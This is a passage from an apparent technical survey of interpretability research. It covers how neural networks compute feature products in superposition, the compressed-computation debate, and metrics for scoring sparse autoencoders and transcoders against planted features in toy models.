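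Their construction shares neurons among pairs. Each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it is active only when at least two inputs in its subset are 1. Averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both input 1 and input 2 gives an estimate of their AND. If both inputs are 1, every neuron in this group outputs at least 1. If only input 1 is on, a neuron in the group outputs 0 unless its subset contains another input that is on. When each input joins a subset with probability $p$, one other such input activates a fraction $p$ of the group, so the average is about $p$ instead of 0. For a layer of $h$ neurons, the construction uses $p = \log^2 m / \sqrt h$. A wider layer therefore has smaller errors, while each pair still has about $hp^2 = \log^4 m$ neurons to average over.

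According to the paper's abstract, the required width is about $m^{2/3}$ neurons, up to logarithmic factors, even when the inputs are in superposition. This figure applies to deep networks, which alternate between computing ANDs and correcting errors. The paper's theorems show that a single layer needs only a power of $\log m$ neurons if each input has its own coordinate, and about $\sqrt m$ if the inputs are in superposition. All these results are for very large $m$, and the logarithmic factors can be large. Shi and colleagues calculate that one of them, $\log^8 m$, is about 25 billion for a million inputs.

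Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found a limit to how far sharing neurons among features can reduce the number needed. They consider an architecture that can compute any ordered list of $m'$ ANDs, given the right parameters. Each list requires different parameters, so the parameters must hold enough bits to specify a list, on the order of $m' \log m'$. A network with a fixed number of $h \times h$ matrices and a fixed precision holds about $h^2$ bits. It therefore needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons, and their own construction comes close with $\sqrt{m'} \log m'$. By this count, $h$ neurons can compute at most about $h^2 / \log h$ features, although they can store exponentially many. Universal-AND can use fewer neurons because it is a single fixed function, whereas the limit applies to an architecture that must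 handle every list.

### Dense circuits in place of planted pairs

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on Universal-AND to see whether they would find such a construction. The main experiment had 100 inputs, each with its own coordinate, and 1,000 ReLU neurons followed by a linear readout. Exactly three inputs were active at a time, so true ANDs were rare, and Newgas weighted the loss to make pairs with zero, one and two active members count equally.

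The trained networks solved the task with dense weights. Each neuron's input weights took one of two values, positive or negative, in no visible pattern, and every neuron contributed to every output. Typical values were 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any chosen pair, the neurons then fall into four classes:

- **A** has positive weights on both inputs (about 56 percent of neurons).
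- **B1** has a positive weight on the first input and a negative weight on the second (19 percent).
- **B2** has a negative weight on the first input and a positive weight on the second (19 percent).
- **C** has negative weights on both (6 percent).

With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their outputs are as follows.

| Class | Neither input active | Only the first | Only the second | Both |
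|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × (A − B1 − B2 + C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For example, when both inputs are active, a B1 neuron computes 0.1 − 0.25 + 0.05 = −0.1, which the ReLU sets to zero. No single class computes the AND, but the combination in the last row does.

A third active input adds noise to these values, but the zeros remain zero on average. If $x_2$ is 0, classes A and B1 behave alike on average because they differ only in their weight on $x_2$. B2 and C also behave alike for this reason, so the four averages cancel whatever else is active. Hänni and colleagues use the same combination, adding the neurons whose two weights agree in sign and subtracting the others, to prove that a sufficiently wide random layer also makes every AND readable. Training the first layer may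 therefore contribute little. When Newgas froze that layer at random values and trained only the rest, the readout weights formed a similar pattern. The two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor.

The dense solution persisted even with 4,950 neurons, enough for each pair of inputs to have its own. Newgas offers two reasons: averaging over many neurons reduces noise, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours spreading a computation across many neurons. Newgas also estimates that the dense circuit has less noise than the sparse construction when few inputs are active, but the estimate is for large networks. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the formula for $p$ gives about 0.67, so even the sparse construction would connect each neuron to about two thirds of the inputs.

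When ten or more inputs were active, some networks output roughly $0.4(x_i + x_j)$ instead of computing ANDs, particularly when they had no more neurons than inputs. An output of exactly this form is 0.8 when both inputs are active and 0.4 when only one is, so a test that counts outputs above 0.6 as true would mark every AND correct even though the network only adds. Features with graded strengths would reveal the difference, because a sum and a product then disagree on most inputs.

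Planted pairs can remain visible in the weights even when no neuron is dedicated to a single pair. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons to detect whether both inputs in any of eight planted pairs were active. Each input belonged to one pair. The network could have used one neuron per pair, but in the run they describe, it used six neurons for one pair and four for another, with two neurons shared between them. Other neurons had negative output weights and responded when an input appeared without its partner, a computation that was not part of the target.

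Even so, they could identify the pairs from the first layer by taking the absolute values of its weights and matching each input to the one with the most similar weights across neurons. Across a range of network sizes, this almost always recovered every pair if the network had enough training data to learn the task well. It could not work on Universal-AND, where every pair is a target, so no input has a special partner.

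### The compressed-computation dispute

A network that computes in superposition computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, relying on sparse inputs to keep interference low. Researchers disagreed about whether one trained toy model, the compressed-computation model of *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, does this. The model receives 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1 and must output $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each. A fixed random matrix $W_E$ maps the inputs to a 1,000-dimensional vector. Fifty ReLU neurons read this vector and add their output to it, and the transpose of $W_E$ maps the result to the outputs. The target contains no products, but it raises the same question of how 50 neurons can handle 100 functions.

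A naive network would give one neuron to each of 50 of the 100 inputs and ignore the other 50. Ignoring an active input produces a squared error of 1/6 on average, so the naive loss per active feature is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network did better and responded similarly to all 100 inputs. The paper, which uses the model to test parameter decomposition, still avoids the term "computation in superposition" because the solution seemed to depend less on sparsity than the term implies.

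Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the random matrix. Its 100 directions are not quite perpendicular, and two of them typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in magnitude. The path that bypasses the neurons therefore returns $W_E^{\top} W_E x$ instead of $x$, and the neurons have to make up the difference. In effect, they train on

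$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^{\top} W_E.$$

With $M$ set to zero, networks no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixing term also returned to the naive loss as soon as training continued without that term. When $M$ was random, the advantage grew with the size of its entries, up to about 0.03. The weights are further evidence that the network used $M$, since the neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50-dimensional space where $M$ has positive eigenvalues. The low loss came from $M$, a linear map that nobody had meant to plant. Some of the mechanism remains unclear, because weights that Bhagat and colleagues built from $M$ beat the naive loss but did not match the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the loss curves come from single runs.

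In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the bypass, so that $M$ is zero. Their network still learned half the functions and dropped the rest when trained on squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. So did networks trained with other exponents from 2.5 to 8. Higher exponents penalize large errors more heavily relative to small ones. For example, one error of 1 has the same sum of squares as sixteen errors of 0.25, but its fourth power is 1, while theirs sum to 0.0625.

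In the resulting network, each input activates a "codeword" of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve codewords. To test this description, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations produced by one input and placed them on the codeword neurons of a second input. In every pair they tried, the largest output was then the one for the second input. They also rebuilt the network from the codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the readout. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the original's, compared with about 28 times for the naive solution.

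*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports the same contrast between the two losses in a larger set of 400 toy networks. It measures cross-talk, the amount that a linear readout of one feature picks up from the others. After training on the fourth power of the error, the best readouts had almost exactly the least average squared cross-talk possible for that number of features and neurons. After training on squared error, they had 19 to 32 times as much. The near-minimum cross-talk indicates that the network represented its features evenly instead of neglecting some of them, but not that it learned a clever geometry, because a random arrangement of features also comes within 0.05 percent of the minimum.

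### More products than units must mean error

For a bilinear layer, a short argument shows when a planted target is out of reach. If $q_a(x)$ is the product that unit $a$ computes, every linear readout of $h$ units has the form

$$c_1 q_1(x) + c_2 q_2(x) + \dots + c_h q_h(x).$$

A layer with $h$ units has at most $h$ linearly independent readouts. If the planted features are linearly independent, products of different pairs are too, so the layer cannot compute $R > h$ planted products exactly. The limit also holds for sparse inputs, because an input with only features $i$ and $j$ active makes their product nonzero and all other products zero. Features in superposition face a further limit, because there are only $d(d+1)/2$ linearly independent quadratic functions in $d$ dimensions.

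The size of the error depends on how the experimenter measures it. Suppose that the feature strengths are independent, follow the same distribution and are equally likely to be positive or negative. The products are then uncorrelated and have equal variance, and $h$ hidden functions can explain at most $h$ products' worth of it. On average, the readouts leave at least a share

$$1 - \frac{h}{R}$$

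of the variance unexplained. A layer that computes $h$ products exactly and ignores the rest reaches this bound, so under squared error, sharing units among products can never beat dropping some of them.

The argument depends only on the number of hidden functions, so it holds for other nonlinearities. In the compressed-computation model, the targets $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ are nearly uncorrelated when inputs are sparse. If each input is active 2 percent of the time, the corresponding bound is less than 1 percent below the naive loss. A layer of 50 neurons could not have beaten the naive baseline by more than that on clean labels, so any larger improvement was a sign that the target contained something other than $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$.

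A large share of unexplained variance can go together with small individual errors. The cross-talk minimum that Borobia and colleagues use applies directly to bilinear layers, whose hidden vector is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by one product. If every readout gives its own product a coefficient of 1, the unwanted coefficients have a root-mean-square size of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{R - h}{h(R - 1)}}.$$

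For 4,950 products and 1,000 units, this is only 0.028, but the bound on unexplained variance is 80 percent. On most inputs the wanted product is zero, and the readout returns only small contributions from other products. An experimenter who checks only inputs where the wanted pair is active would find the readout accurate, but its squared error averaged over all inputs would be mostly interference.

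Trained bilinear layers reach exact solutions when they have enough units. Arefin, Heidari and colleagues (2026) prove in *CP-MLPs* that a layer with one output needs as many units as its interaction matrix has positive or negative eigenvalues, whichever number is larger. A planted product of two different features contributes one positive and one negative eigenvalue, so $k$ products of separate features require $k$ units. They trained layers on six planted quadratic functions in eight dimensions. The loss fell to the limit of numerical precision with the predicted number of units, but stayed near the variance of the target with one fewer.

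Gated layers can also compute an exact product, but they need two units to do it. For both ReLU and Swish, $\sigma(z) - \sigma(-z) = z$, which gives

$$x_1 x_2 = \sigma(x_1)\,x_2 - \sigma(-x_1)\,x_2.$$

Arefin and colleagues trained gated layers on $x_1 x_2$ and found that they fitted it almost perfectly once they had two units. An answer key with one unit per product would be wrong for such a network. A layer can also fit poorly even when it is wide enough. A SwiGLU variant that uses the same direction in both branches can represent $x_1 x_2$ exactly with four units, but its error stayed near 0.001 in one experiment and fell below one trillionth in another.

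### Checking a trained toy before using it as an answer key

An experimenter can check a trained bilinear layer's function completely by writing its symmetrised tensor in the planted feature coordinates and comparing every coefficient with the intended one. This reveals both missing and unplanted products. If the planted features are linearly dependent, the coefficients are not unique, so the experimenter has to compare the symmetrised tensors themselves. A match confirms what the layer computes, but does not show whether one unit multiplies two features or a pair of units computes the product as a difference of squares. Knowing the function may be enough to score a transcoder on the products it finds, but scoring a parameter decomposition also requires knowing how the weights implement those products.

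ReLU and gated layers have no such finite list of coefficients, so researchers have to rely on experiments. They should measure each output's error on inputs where its features are inactive as well as where they are active, and compare the network's loss with that of a network that drops some products and one that only adds. Retraining without any bypass or embedding shows whether the advantage depends on them, as it did in the compressed-computation model. Researchers also need a control with a random, frozen first layer, because Hänni and colleagues warn that a linear probe may detect ANDs that the network never uses.

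The strongest evidence for a proposed mechanism comes from intervening on it and rebuilding the network from its description, but the description can be incomplete even when the rebuilt network works. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their network as ground truth for testing parameter decomposition and other methods. However, they cannot yet fully explain why weights within a codeword differ, and making those weights equal increases the loss. If a method's results differ from the codewords, the method may be wrong, or it may have found part of the mechanism that their description omits.

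## How recovery is measured

A method applied to a toy model with planted features returns directions, activation strengths and sometimes a rule for computing outputs from inputs. Any of these can be right while the others are wrong, so researchers measure recovery in several ways.

### Reconstruction

Explained variance compares a method's reconstruction error with the total variation in the data. For activation vectors $x$ and reconstructions $\hat x$,

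$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat x\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}x\|^2}.$$

Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and predicting the mean every time scores 0. For a transcoder, the MLP's output replaces $x$. The formula does not use the planted features, so a dictionary with the wrong directions can still score 1, as the merged "dog and golden retriever" dictionary does. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error, reconstructed best in the synthetic benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso but matched the planted features poorly.

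Explained variance also gives little weight to rare products. Suppose a layer writes two products of 0-or-1 features to separate outputs, one nonzero on 25 percent of inputs and the other on 0.25 percent. A method that recovers the common product but misses the rare one still explains about 99 percent of the variance.

### Directions

Let $d_1, \dots, d_n$ be the planted directions and $g_1, \dots, g_N$ the learned ones, all of length one. Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) takes the cosine between each planted direction and its nearest learned direction, then averages:

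$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j |d_i \cdot g_j|.$$

*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, which credits the measure to Sharkey and colleagues (2022), leaves out the absolute value, so a learned direction opposite to the true one does not count as a match.

MMCS behaves like recall because it is high when every planted feature has a good match, no matter how many spurious latents the dictionary contains. Reverse MMCS behaves like precision because it averages over the latents instead, using each one's cosine similarity to its nearest planted direction. With four perpendicular planted features, 100 latents that all copy feature 1 have a reverse MMCS of 1 but a forward MMCS of 0.25.

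Both versions allow several vectors to share a partner. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching $M$ with the largest total cosine, and averages over the matched pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(n, N)} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} |d_i \cdot g_j|.$$

Suppose two features are perpendicular, and a dictionary has two latents, one halfway between the features and one perpendicular to both. MMCS is 0.71 because both features match the halfway latent, but MCC is 0.35 because it lets only one of them match that latent. In large dictionaries the difference can be small. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs trained from different random seeds on an MLP output of the language model Pythia-160M, and found that requiring one-to-one matches lowered the average cosine only slightly.

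When a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, MCC excludes the unmatched features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents for their 16,384 planted features, so even an SAE with an MCC of 1 would leave three quarters of the features unmatched.

Another measure is uniqueness, the number of different planted features that are the nearest match of at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. Low uniqueness indicates duplicates, but uniqueness can be high even when the matches are poor. If each of $N$ random latents has a roughly random nearest match among $n$ planted features, the expected uniqueness is about $\frac{n}{N}(1 - e^{-N/n})$. This is 0.63 for equal numbers of latents and features, and 0.88 for 4,096 latents and 16,384 features.

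Most of these comparisons use latents' write directions, but read directions can be matched too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) matches the latents of two SAEs once by read direction and once by write direction. It warns that both matchings can give a latent the same partner even when the cosines are only moderate, so agreement between the matchings is weaker evidence than a high cosine.

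### What random directions score

A dictionary that has learned nothing still has an MMCS well above zero, because each planted feature is compared with many latents and only the best match counts. In $d$ dimensions, the chance that a random direction has a cosine larger than $t$ in magnitude with a given feature shrinks roughly as $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $N$ random latents, about one reaches the value of $t$ at which $N e^{-dt^2/2} = 1$, so the chance level is roughly

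$$\text{MMCS}_{\text{chance}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}}.$$

For 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, this gives 0.40. The exact distribution, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso state, gives a slightly lower average of about 0.36. Their shortcut formula omits the factor of 2 and gives 0.11 for their benchmark, for which they report 0.15. For the reverse MMCS, the number of features $n$ replaces $N$.

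A raw MMCS of 0.5 would be a poor result in this setting because the exact chance level, the score expected from random latents, is 0.36. Rescaling so that chance is 0 and perfect recovery is 1 gives (0.5 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or about 0.22. The correction also matters when comparing dictionaries of different sizes, since ten times as many random latents would raise the approximate chance level from 0.40 to 0.46.

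Chance levels are much higher in very small toy models, where the formula no longer applies. In two dimensions, five random latents already have an average MMCS of about 0.94, so a recovery threshold of 0.9 would not distinguish recovery from chance. A high threshold is informative in 100 dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions and counted a feature as recovered only if its best cosine similarity with a latent exceeded 0.8.

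### When a latent fires, and how strongly

A latent can write in the right direction but fire on the wrong inputs. To check this, an experimenter treats each latent as a detector for its matched feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is active, recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

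F1 also has a chance level. A latent that fires on every input has recall 1 and precision equal to the feature's frequency $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. That is 0.57 for a feature active on 40 percent of inputs, the highest base rate in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, but 0.005 for a product that is nonzero on 0.25 percent of inputs.

F1 ignores how strongly a latent fires. Suppose two features have strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$, each between 0.5 and 1 when active. A latent that computes $\text{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 - 1)$ fires exactly when both are active, so it gets a perfect F1 score as a detector for their product. But when both strengths are 0.6, the latent outputs 0.2 and the product is 0.36.

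The mean L2 ratio checks size where cosine similarity checks only direction. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* uses it to compare each true weight vector $t_i$ with the corresponding vector $\hat t_{m(i)}$ in the learned component that has the largest cosine with it:

$$\text{ML2R} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\|\hat t_{m(i)}\|}{\|t_i\|}.$$

On a toy model with 40 features in 10 dimensions, the paper's learned components had an MMCS of 0.996 but a mean L2 ratio of 0.935, so they pointed in nearly the right directions but were too short on average. A mean ratio of 1 can still hide errors, because one vector at half its correct length and another at 1.5 times its correct length average to 1. In a bilinear layer, the lengths of individual rows are arbitrary, so the ratio should compare the product $\|p_r\|\,\|w_r\|\,\|v_r\|$ for each learned unit with the same product for the planted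 one.

SAEs can shrink activation strengths in a similar way. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measured this by keeping each input's set of active latents fixed and re-optimising only their strengths. For an SAE trained with a penalty on total activation, the re-optimised strengths were on average 22.5 percent higher than the SAE's own. For a TopK SAE, they were almost unchanged.

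### Sensitivity and ablation

Transcoders and weight decompositions make claims about computation, so a test should also examine how outputs depend on inputs. The Jacobian $J(x)$ of a layer is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Jacobian alignment, which can also serve as a training penalty, is the cosine between the Jacobian of the original layer and that of its replacement, treating each matrix as one long vector:

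$$\frac{\langle J(x), \hat J(x) \rangle}{\|J(x)\|\,\|\hat J(x)\|}.$$

Experimenters compute the cosine similarity between the layer's derivatives and the replacement's at each input, then average over inputs. Suppose a layer computes $x_1 x_2$, whose derivatives are $(x_2, x_1)$, and the replacement is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, whose derivatives are $(1, 1)$ when it is on and $(0, 0)$ when it is off. At $(1, 0.5)$ both output 0.5, but the cosine similarity is 0.95 because the layer is more sensitive to $x_2$ than to $x_1$, while the replacement is equally sensitive to both. At $(0.8, 0)$ both output 0, but a small increase in $x_2$ would increase the layer's output and leave the replacement's unchanged.

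When one bilinear layer replaces another and neither has biases, both Jacobians are linear in $x$, so if they agree on $d$ linearly independent inputs, the two layers compute the same function. Cosine similarity alone would not establish this because it ignores overall size. Even a perfect match does not show that the replacement's individual latents are right, because the Jacobian sums their contributions.

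Ablation tests latents one at a time by setting each to zero, running the rest of the network and measuring how the outputs change. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* applies a related test to weight components. In one run, it removes half of the components but keeps all those that the active features should need. In another, the half it removes includes those components. Only the second removal should make the outputs much worse.

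Bal's version for SAEs presents one feature at a time and divides the drop in that feature's output by the average change in the others. If $y_i$ is the output for feature $i$ and $y_i^{-j}$ is the same output without latent $j$, then

$$\text{specificity}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,y_i - y_i^{-j}\,]}{\text{mean}_{k \ne i}\ \mathbb{E}\,|\,y_k - y_k^{-j}\,|}.$$

A value near 1 means that ablating the latent affects its own feature no more than any other. A value of 0 can mean that the latent has little effect or that it never fired, so Bal also records the fraction of inputs containing the feature that activate the latent. Ablation can underestimate a latent's importance if another latent has the same effect. Testing planted products requires inputs in which both features of a pair are active, because the product of two different features is zero when only one is present.

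### Cosine matches that never fire

Bal used these tests to check whether a good cosine match implies a causal role. A toy network compressed 32 sparse features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. It reconstructed its inputs through a ReLU and computed no products. Bal trained two TopK SAEs, each with 128 latents, on the network's hidden activations. One was a good SAE with 4 active latents per input, and the other was a deliberately weak one with 13. Bal then matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the nearest write direction.

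Across both SAEs, cosine similarity correlated with the logarithm of ablation specificity at 0.657, so better geometric matches were generally better causal matches. But 17 of the 22 matched latents in the weak SAE never fired when their feature was present. The same was true of 2 latents in the good SAE, both with cosines above 0.999. The two measures differ because cosine similarity compares write directions, while whether a latent fires depends on its read direction and its competition with other latents.

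The paper's abstract says that the 17 latents, out of 22, passed the usual recovery threshold of 0.90, but its main text identifies only one of them, with a cosine of 0.92, as above it. Most of the others were poor matches that a threshold would have excluded. When Bal retrained both SAEs with a fully reproducible procedure, 18 features passed the threshold in the weak SAE, and the latents for 3 of them never fired. On a different operating system, the result was 4 of 19. In the good SAE, 2 out of 22 again never fired. Among latents that did fire, the correlation between cosine and log specificity was 0.859 in the good SAE and 0.471 in the weak one, which suggests that cosine is least reliable when a dictionary is poor.

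Nearly all the failures in the second run involved features that the toy network had stored in pairs pointing in opposite directions. For each pair, the SAE learned a single latent, which fired for one feature but could not fire for the other because activations cannot be negative. The latent still counted as a match for both because the cosine formula used an absolute value. Its write direction was still usable, since forcing one such latent to a negative value strongly and specifically increased the second feature's output. When feature strengths are never negative, using the signed cosine avoids this miscount.

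The experiment is small, with 22 features, two SAEs and, in the second run, a single random seed for each. Bal also tried the procedure on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, but only 7 of 83 concepts passed even a lower threshold of 0.5. One of the latents for those seven concepts never fired, but seven latents are too few to estimate how often this happens.

### Checking language-model benchmarks against planted features

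Planted features also make it possible to check the indirect benchmarks that researchers use on real language models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six quality scores from SAEBench, the standard collection. Three of them could be adapted to synthetic data:

- **Sparse probing** trains a simple classifier on a few latents and measures how well it detects a concept.
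- **Targeted probe perturbation** ablates the latents most important for detecting one concept and checks whether detectors for related concepts still work.
- **Spurious correlation removal** starts from a detector that relies partly on an irrelevant property, and measures how much of this bias disappears when one ablates the latents for that property.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on planted activations from the synthetic benchmark, covering five architectures at seven sparsity levels, and ranked them by each score and by their true quality, measured as either MCC or the F1 of latent firing. These two measures favour different SAEs. As more latents fire per input, false alarms usually lower F1, while MCC stays level or rises.

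Sparse probing agreed reasonably well with MCC. For single planted features, the rank correlation between them was 0.49 to 0.76, depending on how many latents the classifier could use. But at the standard setting, almost every SAE had a probing accuracy above 0.99, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, far above the chance level of about 0.15. Probing accuracy could therefore hardly distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones.

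The ablation-based scores did worse. At its standard setting of 10 ablated latents, targeted probe perturbation had a rank correlation of −0.03 with MCC. Spurious correlation removal had a correlation of 0.65 with 10 ablated latents but −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score lower at the larger setting. Even with 10, a perfect dictionary, with exact directions and activations for 4,096 features, scored below 11 of the trained SAEs. On three variants of the synthetic data, the correlation with 10 ablated latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90.

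These results come from one family of synthetic data, and Chanin could not check the two scores that require real text or a real language model. They do show that an ablation score depends on which latents are ablated, how many, and which detector is used to measure the damage, so intervening on the model does not by itself make the score valid. On a planted model, experimenters can avoid these choices by measuring the planted outputs directly.

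### Pairing inputs with outputs

Chanin's audit also tested an SAE with the right directions but the wrong pairing. Chanin shuffled the write directions among the latents of a published SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B, so that each latent kept its read direction but got another latent's write direction. Three scores that depend only on latent activations did not change beyond noise. For example, sparse probing went from 0.858 to 0.857. The score on a test of whether editing latents changes one attribute of an entity and leaves others alone fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Shuffling would not have changed MMCS and MCC computed on the write directions, because it leaves the set of directions the same.

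Bilinear layers allow more errors of this kind because each planted interaction combines two input directions and one output direction. A method can find all the directions and still combine them wrongly. No published study appears to score these errors directly, so the measure proposed below adapts precision and recall to planted triples.

Let $F$ be a method's replacement for the layer, such as a transcoder or the sum of the components in a weight decomposition. Match the learned input and output directions to the planted ones one-to-one, and number them so that $g_i$ corresponds to $d_i$ and $\hat u_k$ to $u_k$. The strength with which $F$ multiplies inputs $i$ and $j$ into output $k$ is

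$$\hat c_{ijk} = \hat u_k \cdot \big[F(g_i + g_j) - F(g_i) - F(g_j) + F(0)\big].$$

This is Li and colleagues' interaction measure, with learned directions in place of known coordinates. If $F$ is bilinear with tensor $\hat B$, the measure equals $\hat u_k \cdot [\hat B(g_i, g_j) + \hat B(g_j, g_i)]$, an entry of the symmetrised tensor in the learned basis. The formula assumes that the output directions are perpendicular. If they are not, the experimenter replaces $\hat u_k$ with a vector that is perpendicular to the other output directions and has a dot product of 1 with $\hat u_k$.

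If every planted interaction has strength 1, a natural rule is to count a triple as found when $\hat c_{ijk}$ is at least 1/2 and all three directions pass a cosine threshold. The threshold of 1/2 also excludes the small unplanted products that arise from interference. With $S$ as the set of planted triples and $\hat S$ as the set of found ones,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\hat S \cap S|}{|\hat S|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\hat S \cap S|}{|S|}.$$

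Suppose a layer has four perpendicular input features and computes $x_1 x_2\,u_1 + x_3 x_4\,u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are perpendicular. The planted triples are (1, 2, 1) and (3, 4, 2). Four possible replacements score as follows.

| Replacement | MMCS of inputs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2\,u_1 + x_3 x_4\,u_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1 x_3\,u_1 + x_2 x_4\,u_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1 x_2\,u_1 + x_1 x_3\,u_2$ | 0.75 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
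| Every pair, to both outputs | 1 | 1/6 | 1 |

The replacement in the second row reads all four input directions and writes both output directions exactly, but it contains neither planted interaction. Its MCC, uniqueness and mean L2 ratio are still all 1, as is its MMCS for inputs and outputs in both directions. Recall is not enough either, because a replacement that multiplies everything finds every planted triple, as the last row shows.

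Explained variance would often reveal the error in the second row. If the features are independent and equal 0 or 1, the wrong products are usually nonzero on different inputs from the right ones, so $R^2$ is negative. Correlated features can hide the error. If features 2 and 3 are each active on 5 percent of inputs, and each is active 95 percent of the time that the other is, then $x_1 x_3$ nearly always equals $x_1 x_2$. The replacement has an $R^2$ of about 0.90, although its interaction precision and recall are still 0.

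Four features are too few for a real test, because randomly pairing them and assigning the pairs to the outputs would recover each planted triple one time in six. With 100 features in 50 pairs, each with its own output, the chance is one in 4,950. In larger models, random guessing therefore gives an interaction recall close to zero, which is not true of MMCS.

The score can also be too strict. With a cosine threshold of 0.9, it would reject a difference of two squares that exactly equals $x_1 x_2$. An experimenter can detect this by recalculating the strengths with the planted directions $d_i$ and $u_k$ in place of the learned ones. If the scores are high in the planted basis and low in the learned basis, the method found the right function but described it with different parts.

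An SAE does not specify which directions are paired, but the experimenter can train one SAE on the layer's inputs and another on its outputs, and use the layer itself as $F$. If the planted directions are perpendicular and both SAEs find them exactly, precision and recall are automatically 1. However, errors in the directions multiply. If both input directions and the output direction have a cosine of 0.8 with the planted ones, and the rest of each input direction has no effect on the layer's output, the measured strength falls to 0.8³, or about 0.51, which is barely enough for the feature to count as found.

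## Sparse autoencoders on synthetic activations

An SAE needs only activation vectors, so most synthetic tests of SAEs do not include products of features. They measure how well an SAE recovers the features that a bilinear layer would multiply. An SAE that cannot find those features is unlikely to find their products.

### Early success in 2022

In 2022, Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, tested whether SAEs recover planted directions or merely find a dictionary that reconstructs the activations well. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and built each activation vector from about five of them. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained SAEs with different sparsity penalties and dictionary sizes and measured MMCS.

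The SAEs recovered nearly all the planted directions when the penalty was between about 0.03 and 0.3. With a weaker penalty, an SAE could reconstruct the activations well but still match the planted features poorly. With a much stronger penalty, too few latents fired. Dictionaries up to eight times the size of the planted one also worked, although larger dictionaries needed stronger penalties. Other researchers have since reproduced these results.

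The Conjecture team also looked for signs of a good setting that can be measured without knowing the true features. These included the point at which some latents stop firing altogether, plateaus in the training loss, and agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. On the toy data, these signs indicated roughly the right settings. On MLP activations from a language model with 31 million parameters, they did not consistently indicate any setting.

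### Composed features in place of planted ones

Researchers later found a much smaller toy model on which SAEs learned combinations of the planted features instead of the individual features. Each input represented one of two shapes in one of two colours. A network with two hidden dimensions stored the shapes in opposite directions along one axis and the colours in opposite directions along the other. SAEs trained on the hidden vectors mostly learned the four diagonal directions, each representing a pair such as "red circle".

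Critics objected that the data may not single out the planted axes, in which case the SAEs made no mistake. This objection can be checked for each of the experiment's three versions by comparing the sparsity penalties of two dictionaries, one with the four planted directions and one with the four diagonals. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly.

In the simplest version, the shape and the colour always had the same strength, so every data point lay on a diagonal. Four features, one for each combination such as "red circle" or "blue circle", would produce identical data if they appeared one at a time. The objection is therefore correct for this version, because no method could recover the planted features from these activations.

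In another version, the strengths $s$ and $c$ were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the points filled a square evenly. The data now do single out the planted axes, because the two coordinates are independent along them but not along the diagonals. For example, a point near a corner of the square is far out along one diagonal and must be near zero on the other. Independent component analysis, a method that searches for independent coordinates, could use this fact, but an SAE's loss does not reward independence. The planted dictionary has an average penalty of

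$$\mathbb{E}[s + c] = 1,$$

and the diagonal dictionary has

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt2\,\max(s, c)\big] = \tfrac{2\sqrt2}{3} \approx 0.94.$$

The diagonals therefore give a lower loss, even though the data contain enough information to find the planted features. Counting active latents would not identify the planted features either, since both dictionaries almost always use two latents.

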